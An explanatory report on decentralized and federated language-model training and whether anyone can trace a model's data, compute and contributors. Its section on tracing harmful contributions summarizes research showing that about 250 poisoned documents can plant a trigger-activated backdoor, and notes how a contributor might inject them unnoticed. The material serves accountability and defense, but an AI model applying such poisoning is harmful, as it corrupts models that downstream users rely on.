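# Decentralized Training and Accountability: Who Can Say How a Model Was Made?

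## What is decentralized training, and how does it work?

Decentralized training is a way of building an artificial intelligence model on computers that belong to many independent parties, usually connected over the ordinary internet. The largest AI companies use the same techniques to spread training over several of their own data centers when one site can't supply enough electricity. In the past, a large model was trained in a single data center, whose owner bought the chips, chose the text and kept the logs, so outsiders knew whom to ask about the model. When the computers belong to dozens of owners on several continents, it is less clear whom to ask, and how much less clear depends on how the parties divide the work.

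### Training on one site

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values determine what the model can do. Training is the search for good values. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares the predictions with the tokens that came next. The size of the error is called the loss. The computer then calculates the gradient, a list that shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Finally, it uses a rule called an optimizer to turn the gradient into a small change to every parameter, in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step repeats this with a new batch.

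No single chip is fast enough to train a large model, so developers run many copies of the model at once, each on its own part of the batch. This is called data parallelism. At every step, the chips average their gradients and then make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. To do this, the chips have to send a number for every parameter across the network at each step, which is why AI data centers need such fast connections between chips.

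Household internet connections are far too slow to exchange gradients at every step of training a large model. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing in AI, calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek v3 this way. The model has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 steps. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

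### One round of low-communication training

The remedy is for the copies to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. Strangers helped train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet using SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo in enough detail to follow one round from start to finish.

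At the start of the round every contributor holds the same shared model, whose parameters together make up a long list $\theta$. Contributor $r$ copies it and trains the copy for $H$ steps on an assigned share of the data, with no outside communication at all. In Covenant-72B, $H$ was 30. The copy has now drifted to new values, $\theta_r$, and the contributor subtracts:

$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$$

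The result is the pseudo-gradient. It has one entry per parameter, like a true gradient, and the optimizer treats it like one, but it sums up many steps of training instead of one. Each contributor compresses its pseudo-gradient into a smaller approximation, $\hat{\Delta}_r$, and uploads it. Every participant then downloads the $R$ contributions selected for that round, averages them, and makes the same change to the shared model:

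$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_r$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far to move. If a parameter is 5.0 in the shared model, and one contributor's training lowers it to 4.6 and another's to 4.8, the pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, and their average is 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 1 and no compression, the next shared value is 4.7, halfway between the two local results. The original DiLoCo also adds momentum in this last step, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up from round to round. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than plain averaging.

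SparseLoCo compresses the pseudo-gradient drastically. The contributor divides it into blocks of 4,096 entries, keeps only the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to two bits. Most of the information from that round is therefore not sent, but the contributor saves it in an error-feedback buffer. The contributor shrinks the buffer's contents slightly and adds them to the next round's pseudo-gradient before compressing it. A small but persistent change in a parameter accumulates in the buffer until it is large enough to send.

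These methods are not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, and they reduce model quality. The DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss with up to 500 local steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Drawing on later measurements, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating that trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a run would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one for the same result. This figure is best treated as a rough warning, because it extrapolates so far beyond eight sites.

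Participants see little of each other's training, which matters to anyone who later wants to reconstruct a run. In Covenant-72B, each contributor processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so a single pseudo-gradient from 30 steps condensed almost 12 million tokens of training. The other participants received a compressed list of parameter changes. They did not see the 30 steps and could not recover the text from the list. After the averaging, everyone began the next round from a model that contained everyone else's changes.

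### What the saving amounts to

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, so at the usual 32 bits per number, an uncompressed gradient is 288 gigabytes. Uploading it would take nearly six hours at the 110 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues assume. A local training step took about 40 seconds, so synchronizing at every step would have meant waiting nearly six hours for each 40 seconds of work.

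Waiting 30 steps between exchanges cuts the traffic thirtyfold but still leaves six hours of upload after every 20 minutes of computing. With compression, each surviving entry needs two bits for its value and twelve for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. This makes the upload about 146 times smaller, shrinking the 288 gigabytes to roughly two. Over the 30 steps, a contributor uploads two gigabytes instead of some 8,600, so the two measures together cut the traffic by a factor of more than four thousand.

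Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, against 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. However, the data volumes and stated connection speeds imply a longer communication time. Uploading two gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes about 143 seconds, and downloading the other contributors' files at the stated 500 megabits a second would add around ten minutes. Presumably the actual connections were faster than the stated limits. The saving in data volume comes from the design of the compression, so it doesn't depend on connection speed.

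### Splitting the model and borrowing text

In data parallelism, every contributor needs hardware that can hold the entire model, which excludes most home computers. Model parallelism removes that requirement by dividing the parameters among machines. In the most common version, different machines hold different layers, the stages that text passes through in order. The first machine computes its layers and sends the intermediate results, known as activations, to the next, and corrections pass back along the same chain. The machines must exchange a lot of data, but Epoch AI notes that doubling a model's width doubles the communication and quadruples the computation, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research, a startup, reduces the communication further by compressing the activations to make them up to 100 times smaller. It trained a model of 8 billion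 parameters this way, and one of 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

A contributor to such a run may never have a working model. Even if it gave an inspector everything on its disks, the inspector would have only a slice of the model, which is unusable without the slices that others hold.

Volunteers can also contribute to a later stage of development, reinforcement learning, without handling any gradients. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute and can be done anywhere. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect, another startup, started from an existing model of 32 billion parameters and had more than 800 machines generate attempts, which a separate group of training machines then used to update the parameters. Volunteers' machines need time to download each new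 version, so such systems let them use a copy that is a few steps out of date, often two to five. The company discarded problems on which all attempts scored alike, since those didn't show which attempts were better, and the generating machines ended up using four times as much compute as the training machines.

INTELLECT-2 may not have improved on its starting model. A later benchmarking study found it slightly worse, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the volunteers. Volunteers here produce the training data by generating text, instead of computing pseudo-gradients on data that someone else picked.

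### Who owns the computers, and who is in charge

Much writing on decentralized training conflates it with distributed training, though the two raise quite different questions of responsibility. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for them. It defines distributed training as a run spread over physically distant pools of compute and coordinated by one central entity, and cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company trained across several data centers. Decentralized training uses compute that a community provides, without a central coordinator. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect and a group of partners trained in 2024 on machines in several countries.

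The algorithms can be identical in both cases, but ownership differs, and so does the number of people an investigator would have to ask. A company that links three of its own data centers still has one set of books and one legal department.

The second definition is harder to apply because almost nothing meets it. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, where all synchronization passes through one server, from operational centralization, where an organization tells the machines what to do and tracks them. A network free of both would be peer-to-peer, with participants finding one another, checking one another's work and reorganizing by themselves when a machine dropped out. As of July 2025, no training protocol they surveyed had fully reached that state, though it was a declared aim. A company organized the INTELLECT-1 run, for example. It seems better to define decentralized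 training by who owns the computers, and to determine separately for each run how much central control remains.

The Covenant-72B team gave up control over who supplied the chips but kept control of nearly everything else. It describes the model as trustless, meaning that participants did not need anybody's approval, but the team designed the model, selected the data, split it into shards and hosted them. An automated validator scored the submissions and chose which ones counted in each round. The files travelled through the storage service of a single company, Cloudflare. When fewer people took part than planned, the team extended the training schedule, and when progress stalled late in the run, it lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.65. The last stage, which taught the model to hold a conversation, took place outside the network of contributors.

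This control over entry separates whitelisted from permissionless runs, terms that come from Lidin and colleagues. A whitelisted run admits only contributors on a list approved by the coordinator. A permissionless run takes anyone with suitable hardware, but that requirement can be demanding. For Covenant-72B, each participant was expected to provide at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, data-center chips far beyond a hobbyist's means. Participants registered on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that was also used to reward them for their work. The ledger shows at least 70 distinct identifiers among the model's contributors. Lidin and colleagues give 70 only as a minimum, and the number of participants may be higher because an identifier can change owners.

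### How far practice has got

Large companies already routinely distribute training, mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about the supply of 80,000 households, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much power to one site. In November, Shilov (2026) described in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* how the biggest clusters were outgrowing single data centers, and how Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect the sites. These networks are very different from the public internet. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training*, Scott Guthrie of Microsoft said the company's links between AI data centers have a capacity of up to 400 terabits. With good enough connections, distance slows training only slightly.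 NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on roughly 3,000 processors split between two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart, and reports over 96% of the speed it had measured at a single site.

Google is interested in the DiLoCo family as much for coping with hardware failures as for training across distant sites. In a conventional run, one failed chip can stop all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the hardware into independent groups, called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the rest. A central synchronizer collects updates from whichever learners are ready after a short grace period, and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. It synchronizes the model in 24 pieces, one at each step, to keep network traffic even.

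The team then tested the design against simulated failures. It assumed 1.2 million chips that each break down once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the hardware spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for a conventional setup that could shrink and regrow in response to failures. A model of 5 billion parameters had almost the same average score on text benchmarks in both setups (69.8 and 69.7). In tests without failures, models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched their conventional counterparts. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips, so the figures for 1.2 million are simulated, and 9 billion parameters is small by current standards. Still, the comparison used the same data and architecture on each side, and it is the best evidence that infrequent synchronization need not damage a model.

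In the same paper, the researchers added spare chips whenever these became free, and at the most generous setting the run finished in 62% of the original time. This has some bearing on record-keeping because the set of machines training the model changed from hour to hour, even within a single company. The system logs events so that engineers can replay them in order and reproduce the run.

Decentralized runs are smaller and fewer. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, used at most 14 groups of machines and 112 processors at a time. The groups trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took several minutes. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the startup Nous Research, uses DeMo, another optimizer that reduces communication. Both runs admitted only approved participants. When its report appeared in March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized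 run, and anyone could join it. Each round used work from an average of 17 contributors, out of about 24 who submitted it.

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on all three models and on two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. Scores are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the sensible ending to a short description, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects on which guessing scores about 25.

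| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Setting | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, whitelisted | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet, whitelisted | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, permissionless | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
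| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly far more capable than its two predecessors. Consilience scored no better than chance on MMLU, though the version tested came from an unfinished project. Covenant-72B also matches the conventional models, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model that equals it in 2026 is still years behind the leading systems. The five models also differ in their data and training recipes, and Covenant-72B's training ended with a special mix of instructions, code and mathematics. Its developers attribute the differences in score mainly to such choices. If they are right, the table provides little evidence about whether decentralization itself hurts performance.

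In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still training then, ended up within the range of compute Epoch AI had given for its predecessors. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while compute for frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

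Epoch AI does not expect them to continue that long, for reasons that have more to do with people and money than with engineering. Compression techniques still have plenty of room to improve, but it is unclear who would lend the chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated protein folding, assembled the largest pool of donated computing on record, and 100 days of its peak output would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining hardware is worth perhaps 30 billion dollars, which would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI infers from these comparisons that decentralized networks have room to grow between 30 and 3,000 times. That range is wide enough to leave the real limit largely unknown, and the upper end assumes that AI training could pay its contributors as well as Bitcoin has paid its miners. Large companies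 can also adopt any technique that the decentralized projects invent, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and they have far more chips to use it on.

Training runs with many owners are well below the frontier for now, and each frontier run that spans many sites has a single owner. But a model below the frontier can still infringe a copyright, leak personal data or help somebody do harm, and the people affected will want to know how it was made.

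### Provenance and accountability

A model's provenance is the record of how it was made. It covers the data, including which texts were used, where they came from and how they were filtered. It also covers the compute, meaning which machines did the work, for how long, and who owned them. The record includes the contributors who submitted updates or generated text, and the procedure, meaning the code, the settings and any changes along the way, such as the lowered $\alpha$ in Covenant-72B. A company that trains a model by itself can in principle hold this entire record, whether or not it lets anyone else see it. A decentralized run has distributed provenance, meaning that different parties hold different parts of the record. The coordinator may know which shard of data it assigned to each contributor, but only the contributor knows what its machines did with it. A public ledger may show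 the identifiers of participants whose names nobody has collected.

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions, and a good record does not create it. In the standard analysis, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator or a parliament. For a model, the actor might be the company that coordinated the training run, the contributors, or whoever released the result. The relation fails if the forum cannot identify any of them or has no power over those it can identify.

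Provenance and accountability don't always go together. A pseudonymous network might publish every update it received but leave a regulator with nobody to summon, while a well-known company that regulators can easily reach might refuse to disclose any of its data sources. Does training on computers owned by many parties make it harder to establish what went into a model, who supplied it and who must answer for the result? Or can open runs give outsiders a better record than closed laboratories do, because so much of their work has to take place in public?

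## Can anyone say what data went into the model?

The answer depends mostly on who holds the text during training. The coordinator may prepare all of it and distribute portions to contributors, leave it with its owners and never see it, or have contributors' machines generate it. Decentralized projects have tried all three approaches, which leave very different records.

### When the coordinator hands out the data

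The contributors to Covenant-72B supplied chips but no text. Lidin and colleagues took about 1.09 trillion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages. They tokenized the pages in advance, and each contributor downloaded its assigned shards. Towards the end of training, they switched to 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, which they describe by type: 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text. They included the ordinary web text to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. Anyone can download and search DCLM, so outsiders know much more about this model's data than closed laboratories usually disclose about theirs.

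Strictly speaking, though, they know only what the coordinator assigned and have to infer what each contributor trained on. A contributor's machine could have skipped part of its shard, repeated an easy part or used other text altogether, and its pseudo-gradient would have had the same format. The run's validator checked for this by testing whether each submission improved the model more on the assigned text than on other text. But a contributor that trained on its whole shard and added a few documents of its own would probably still have passed.

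Even if every contributor was honest, the list of assignments doesn't quite match the text that shaped the model. In an average round, the validator did not use nearly a third of the submissions. The shares could also overlap, so a document one contributor skipped may have reached the model through another. The error-feedback buffer also holds unsent changes, which shrink by 5% a round and so take about 14 rounds, or five hours, to fall by half. An upload can therefore carry the influence of text that the contributor processed hours earlier.

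This matters a lot for finding out whether a particular document was in the training data, or who put it there, but not much for describing the data in general terms.

### When the data stays with its owner

Hospitals, banks and publishers hold text that they can't or won't give to a model developer. Federated learning is a way to train on it anyway. The coordinator sends the current model to each data owner, who trains it locally and returns only the changed parameters. The procedure is much the same as in Covenant-72B, except that the participants bring their own data. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training may have an advantage here, because far more data is privately held than is on the public web, and its owners might agree to training that doesn't require them to transfer it.

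*Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at the University of Cambridge and the startup Flower Labs. It has trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models predicted text better than centrally trained counterparts, and training them took 64 to 512 times less communication than conventional methods. Each participant runs a program called a client, and a private data source can send text only to the client it belongs to. A central server, called the aggregator, picks the participants for each round, sends them the model and averages the results.

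The aggregator can identify the participants in each round. It receives their parameters and some metadata about the training, but no documents. A client may also compress its update or add random noise before sending it, to make individual documents harder to infer. The coordinator has to take the participants' word for the origin, license and content of the text. Where the law requires a summary of the training data, as in the EU and California, the coordinator can do little more than collect the participants' descriptions.

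A newer design keeps each owner's influence in a separate part of the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) use a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because all the owners train against the same frozen model, their experts work together afterwards without joint training. The finished model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time.

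Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one. (The abstract gives an average relative gain of 41%, but the second average is only 24% higher than the first.) In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same compute, and 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute. Keeping the data separate seems to lower the score, but not by much.

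The researchers assembled the seven "closed" datasets themselves as stand-ins, so they knew what was in each, which a real coordinator would not. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an owner misdescribes its data or doesn't know what it has.

An investigator also can't easily recover the training text from the parameters. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, which they chose because they expected it to be the easiest to extract. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and sampled ten continuations. This produced near-copies for 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert's model alone and 0.7% from the combined model. The rate was 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data, presumably because some openings have only one likely continuation. These figures are fairly reassuring for data owners, though Shi and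 colleagues still recommend formal privacy protections for anything sensitive. They are discouraging for an auditor, since the test failed on more than 98% of the documents even with the opening words supplied.

Personal data is even harder to account for. In 2025 Vana, a network on which people pool data about themselves, and Flower Labs announced COLLECTIVE-1, a model that would be trained on such pools. Vana said it held tens of millions of data points, including private messages, health and sleep records, locations and car telemetry. In Flower's (2025) setup, each pool acts as a client, and the party that wants the model never deals with the pools directly. Flower recommends averaging the updates inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into. It also warns of discrepancies in the data, since users upload it themselves.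 If a chat log contains messages from a friend who never agreed to share them, or a health record is invented, it is hard to see who in the chain would notice.

MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* describes a plan to reward users in proportion to how much their data helped train a model, without exposing their identifying information. To pay people this way, somebody has to measure each person's influence on the model's parameters, which is about as detailed as provenance can get. Flower leaves open whether payments would depend on that influence or only on the amount of data contributed.

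### When contributors generate the data

Reinforcement learning reverses the flow of data, because the contributors' machines write the text and send it to the coordinator. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, published the 285,000 problems they used, 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in programming, and named the collections they came from. A contributor's machine could not choose its problems. The software assigned them using a number calculated from the machine's address on a public ledger, the training step and the count of files the machine had already submitted. Anyone with those three values can repeat the calculation and see which problems the machine should have answered. Validators accepted or rejected each file of answers, and a trusted central cluster trained only on the accepted files.

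INTELLECT-2's training run offers better provenance than either of the other arrangements, at least for the data the run itself added. The coordinator can keep every answer the model learned from and the address of the machine that sent it, but the address doesn't identify the machine's owner. The run started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so whatever data went into QwQ-32B also went into INTELLECT-2.

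Prime Intellect soon used the same approach to build a dataset, and anyone could contribute without permission. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that in three days, contributors using 1,253 processors generated four million reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. The company named the models that wrote the traces, chiefly DeepSeek-R1-0528, and published a separate set of answers that had passed its checks. DeepSeek-R1 is too big to run on most single machines, so several contributors often produced one answer together, each computing some of the layers. If an answer failed verification, the validators replayed the stages in order until they found the first faulty machine.

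Many of the problems came from public datasets, and according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), some were questions from forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. The answers are synthetic, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, warns that synthetic text can pass on biases and proprietary content from the training data of the model that wrote it. To trace a SYNTHETIC-2 answer back to its sources, an investigator would need to know what DeepSeek trained on, which Prime Intellect's records don't cover.

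### How much one laboratory knows

Hardly any developer knows the origin of every document in its training data, so it would be unfair to hold these runs to that standard. DCLM comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Common Crawl does not filter for copyright, personal information or quality. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, says the archive follows no common license and tells users to respect the copyrights of third parties. Yet *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists DCLM's raw pool under CC BY 4.0, a license that allows any reuse with attribution. Whoever compiles a collection can license the compilation, but not the pages in it that belong to other people.

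To simulate a closed news archive for FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues picked the news articles out of DCLM, since many of the original publishers restrict access. Covenant-72B was presumably trained on articles like these. An investigator can establish which corpus its developers used and still have little idea whether the writers agreed to that use.

The writers' wishes are often unclear anyway. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large web corpora. Some sites' crawler instructions blocked one AI company but admitted another, named crawlers that don't exist, or contradicted the site's own terms of service.

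Smaller, curated datasets are no better documented. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, found in its first audit, *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, that popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70% of datasets and got it wrong for more than 50%. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) extended the work to nearly 4,000 public datasets. The text datasets were mainly of the kind that developers use after pre-training, for example to teach a model to follow instructions. Only 25% of them had a license that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of the tokens came from at least one source with some such restriction, often because a commercial model had written the text and its owner's terms forbade using the output to build a competitor.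 A dataset's label therefore reveals little about its sources, although the 99.8% doesn't measure illegality, since courts may not enforce all of these terms.

The newest large audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), followed data as it passed from one developer to the next. It began with 152,246 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets, and could link only 39,942 to an identified training dataset. It then checked datasets under permissive licenses, which allow almost any reuse as long as the license text and copyright notice stay with the material. The license text was missing from 96.5% of these datasets. When a dataset did have complete paperwork, only about 28% of the models trained on it preserved the copyright notice. AI developers are doing much worse than programmers usually do, since 74% of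 the ordinary software applications in the same sample had both the license text and a copyright notice.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks models on Hugging Face, found that data transparency was declining. In 2025, models with published parameters but undisclosed data outnumbered fully open ones for the first time.

Most of the gap, then, exists in centralized training too. Covenant-72B's coordinator knows about as much about the origins of DCLM as a company that trained on it in one building would. Decentralization adds uncertainty about how the corpus was used in training. A laboratory with good logs can say which text it used at which step, and can search its corpus later. Covenant-72B's coordinator can search the corpus but has to infer what the contributors did with it. The coordinator of a federated run can't search the corpus. When contributors generate the text,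 the coordinator can search it and say which text was used at which step, but is mainly unsure who the contributors are.

How each copy of the data was acquired may also matter in court. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, courts have so far been more lenient about training than about how a developer acquired the copies it trained on. In a federated run, each data owner acquired its copies separately, and the coordinator may not know how.

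### Tracing a harmful contribution

A backdoor makes a trained model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. An attacker can create one through data poisoning, which means planting documents in the training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. Each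 training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

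The team saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language, and again when it fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language backdoor. The team chose gibberish as an outcome because it is easy to measure, and it is fairly harmless. The experiments also don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a model several times larger. But they undermine the idea that a large quantity of clean data protects a model.

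The result means that a dangerous contribution to a decentralized run can be very small. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, less than 4% of what one Covenant-72B contributor processed in a single round, so their volume alone would not expose them. Covenant-72B's coordinator scaled down unusually large pseudo-gradients so that no single participant could dominate a round, but an attacker may not need to dominate. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, so it is an open question whether a backdoor would survive compression and averaging with some 16 other contributions.

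Finding the source afterwards would be difficult in any model. *Tracing the Data Trail* distinguishes methods that preserve provenance during training from methods that try to infer it later. It concludes that a developer would need either thorough tracing throughout or a map from groups of parameters to the examples that shaped them to link an output to every possible source. Without such a map, investigators have to search the text itself. If the poisoned pages were already in DCLM, they could look for the trigger phrase in the hosted shards, just as a single laboratory would. If a contributor had swapped in its own text, the shards would look clean and the evidence would be only on that contributor's disks. For INTELLECT-2, investigators could read the accepted files and get at least an address. In a federated run like Photon, they would have to ask the data owners, one of whom might be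 the attacker. FlexOlmo offers a way around this, at least in principle, because investigators could switch off one expert at a time and see when the behavior stopped.

### Removing someone's data

People may ask for their data to be removed because a license has expired, for example, or because they never agreed to its use. Deleting a document from a corpus is simple for whoever holds the corpus. Users of The Stack v2, a large collection of computer code, must apply updates that reflect validated removal requests, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Nous Research trained Consilience partly on this collection. But when contributors keep their own copies of the data, each of them has to apply the update, and the coordinator can't easily confirm that they did.

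Removing the document's influence from a trained model is far harder. For a run like Covenant-72B, the arithmetic makes the reason plain. After $T$ rounds the shared model is the starting model minus all the averaged contributions:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\alpha_t}{R_t} \sum_{r=1}^{R_t} \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Here $R_t$ is the number of contributions used in round $t$. If somebody has kept the file, it is easy to subtract one contributor's $\hat{\Delta}$ from the sum. But all the contributors in every later round started from a model that already contained it, so subtracting it doesn't remove its effect on their pseudo-gradients. Removing it exactly means returning to the last checkpoint before the contribution and repeating all the training since. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints, so somebody could try this, but they would need to find the chips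 to run the training again.

The planners of Project Tapestry want to make such corrections routine. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, is organizing this proposed international effort to build a shared model from data that stays with its owners. Its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, from a May 2026 meeting in Paris, describes a versioned history of contributions and the ability to roll back individual updates. At the meeting, Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models, argued that a government or institution might later need to remove the influence of a whole corpus, which is possible only if developers can trace each checkpoint back to its data. Rolling back a single update would run into the problem of indirect effects if other contributors had already built on the result.

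FlexOlmo avoids the problem because no expert learns from another owner's expert. Shi and colleagues guarantee that deleting an expert removes all the influence of its dataset. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. But the guarantee applies only to entire datasets. If a journalist asks a publisher to remove one article, the publisher must either withdraw its whole expert or train a new one, which took 50 billion tokens for FlexOlmo. The Allen Institute for AI has also released FlexOlmo's parameters publicly, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old expert.

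## Can anyone say how much compute was used, and whose?

Estimating a model's training compute requires far less information than accounting for its data. The coordinator normally knows two numbers that are enough for a reasonable estimate of the total. Finding out whose chips were used is much harder, because the information is spread across many parties, some of them pseudonymous.

Several laws use the total compute used in training to decide which models get closer scrutiny. They count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines, training with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) is a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above $10^{25}$, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced models and poses systemic risk.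 California's threshold for a "frontier model" is $10^{26}$, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Crossing such a compute threshold brings legal duties, so developers need an agreed way to count. The European Commission (2025) describes two ways in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

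### Counting from the model

For each token it reads, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as much work again. Training therefore costs roughly six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The values for the three decentralized runs with published benchmark scores are as follows.

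| Run | Parameters × tokens × 6 | Total FLOP | How far below $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion × 1 trillion × 6 | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | about 170 times |
| Consilience | 40 billion × 1.2 trillion × 6 | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | about 35 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion × 1.1 trillion × 6 | $4.75 \times 10^{23}$ | about 21 times |

Covenant-72B's later conversational training, on 14.8 billion tokens, adds only about 1% to its training compute. INTELLECT-1 falls below even the $10^{23}$ FLOP threshold, while one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with just 600 million parameters, exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

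The method still works when training is decentralized because it doesn't depend on the hardware. The coordinator chooses the size of the model, $P$, and counts the training tokens, $D$. Once the parameters are public, anyone can check $P$. For $D$, outsiders have to trust the coordinator, who has to trust that the contributors ran the training steps they were assigned. But if the contributors skipped a tenth of the steps, the estimate would be only about a tenth too high, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%.

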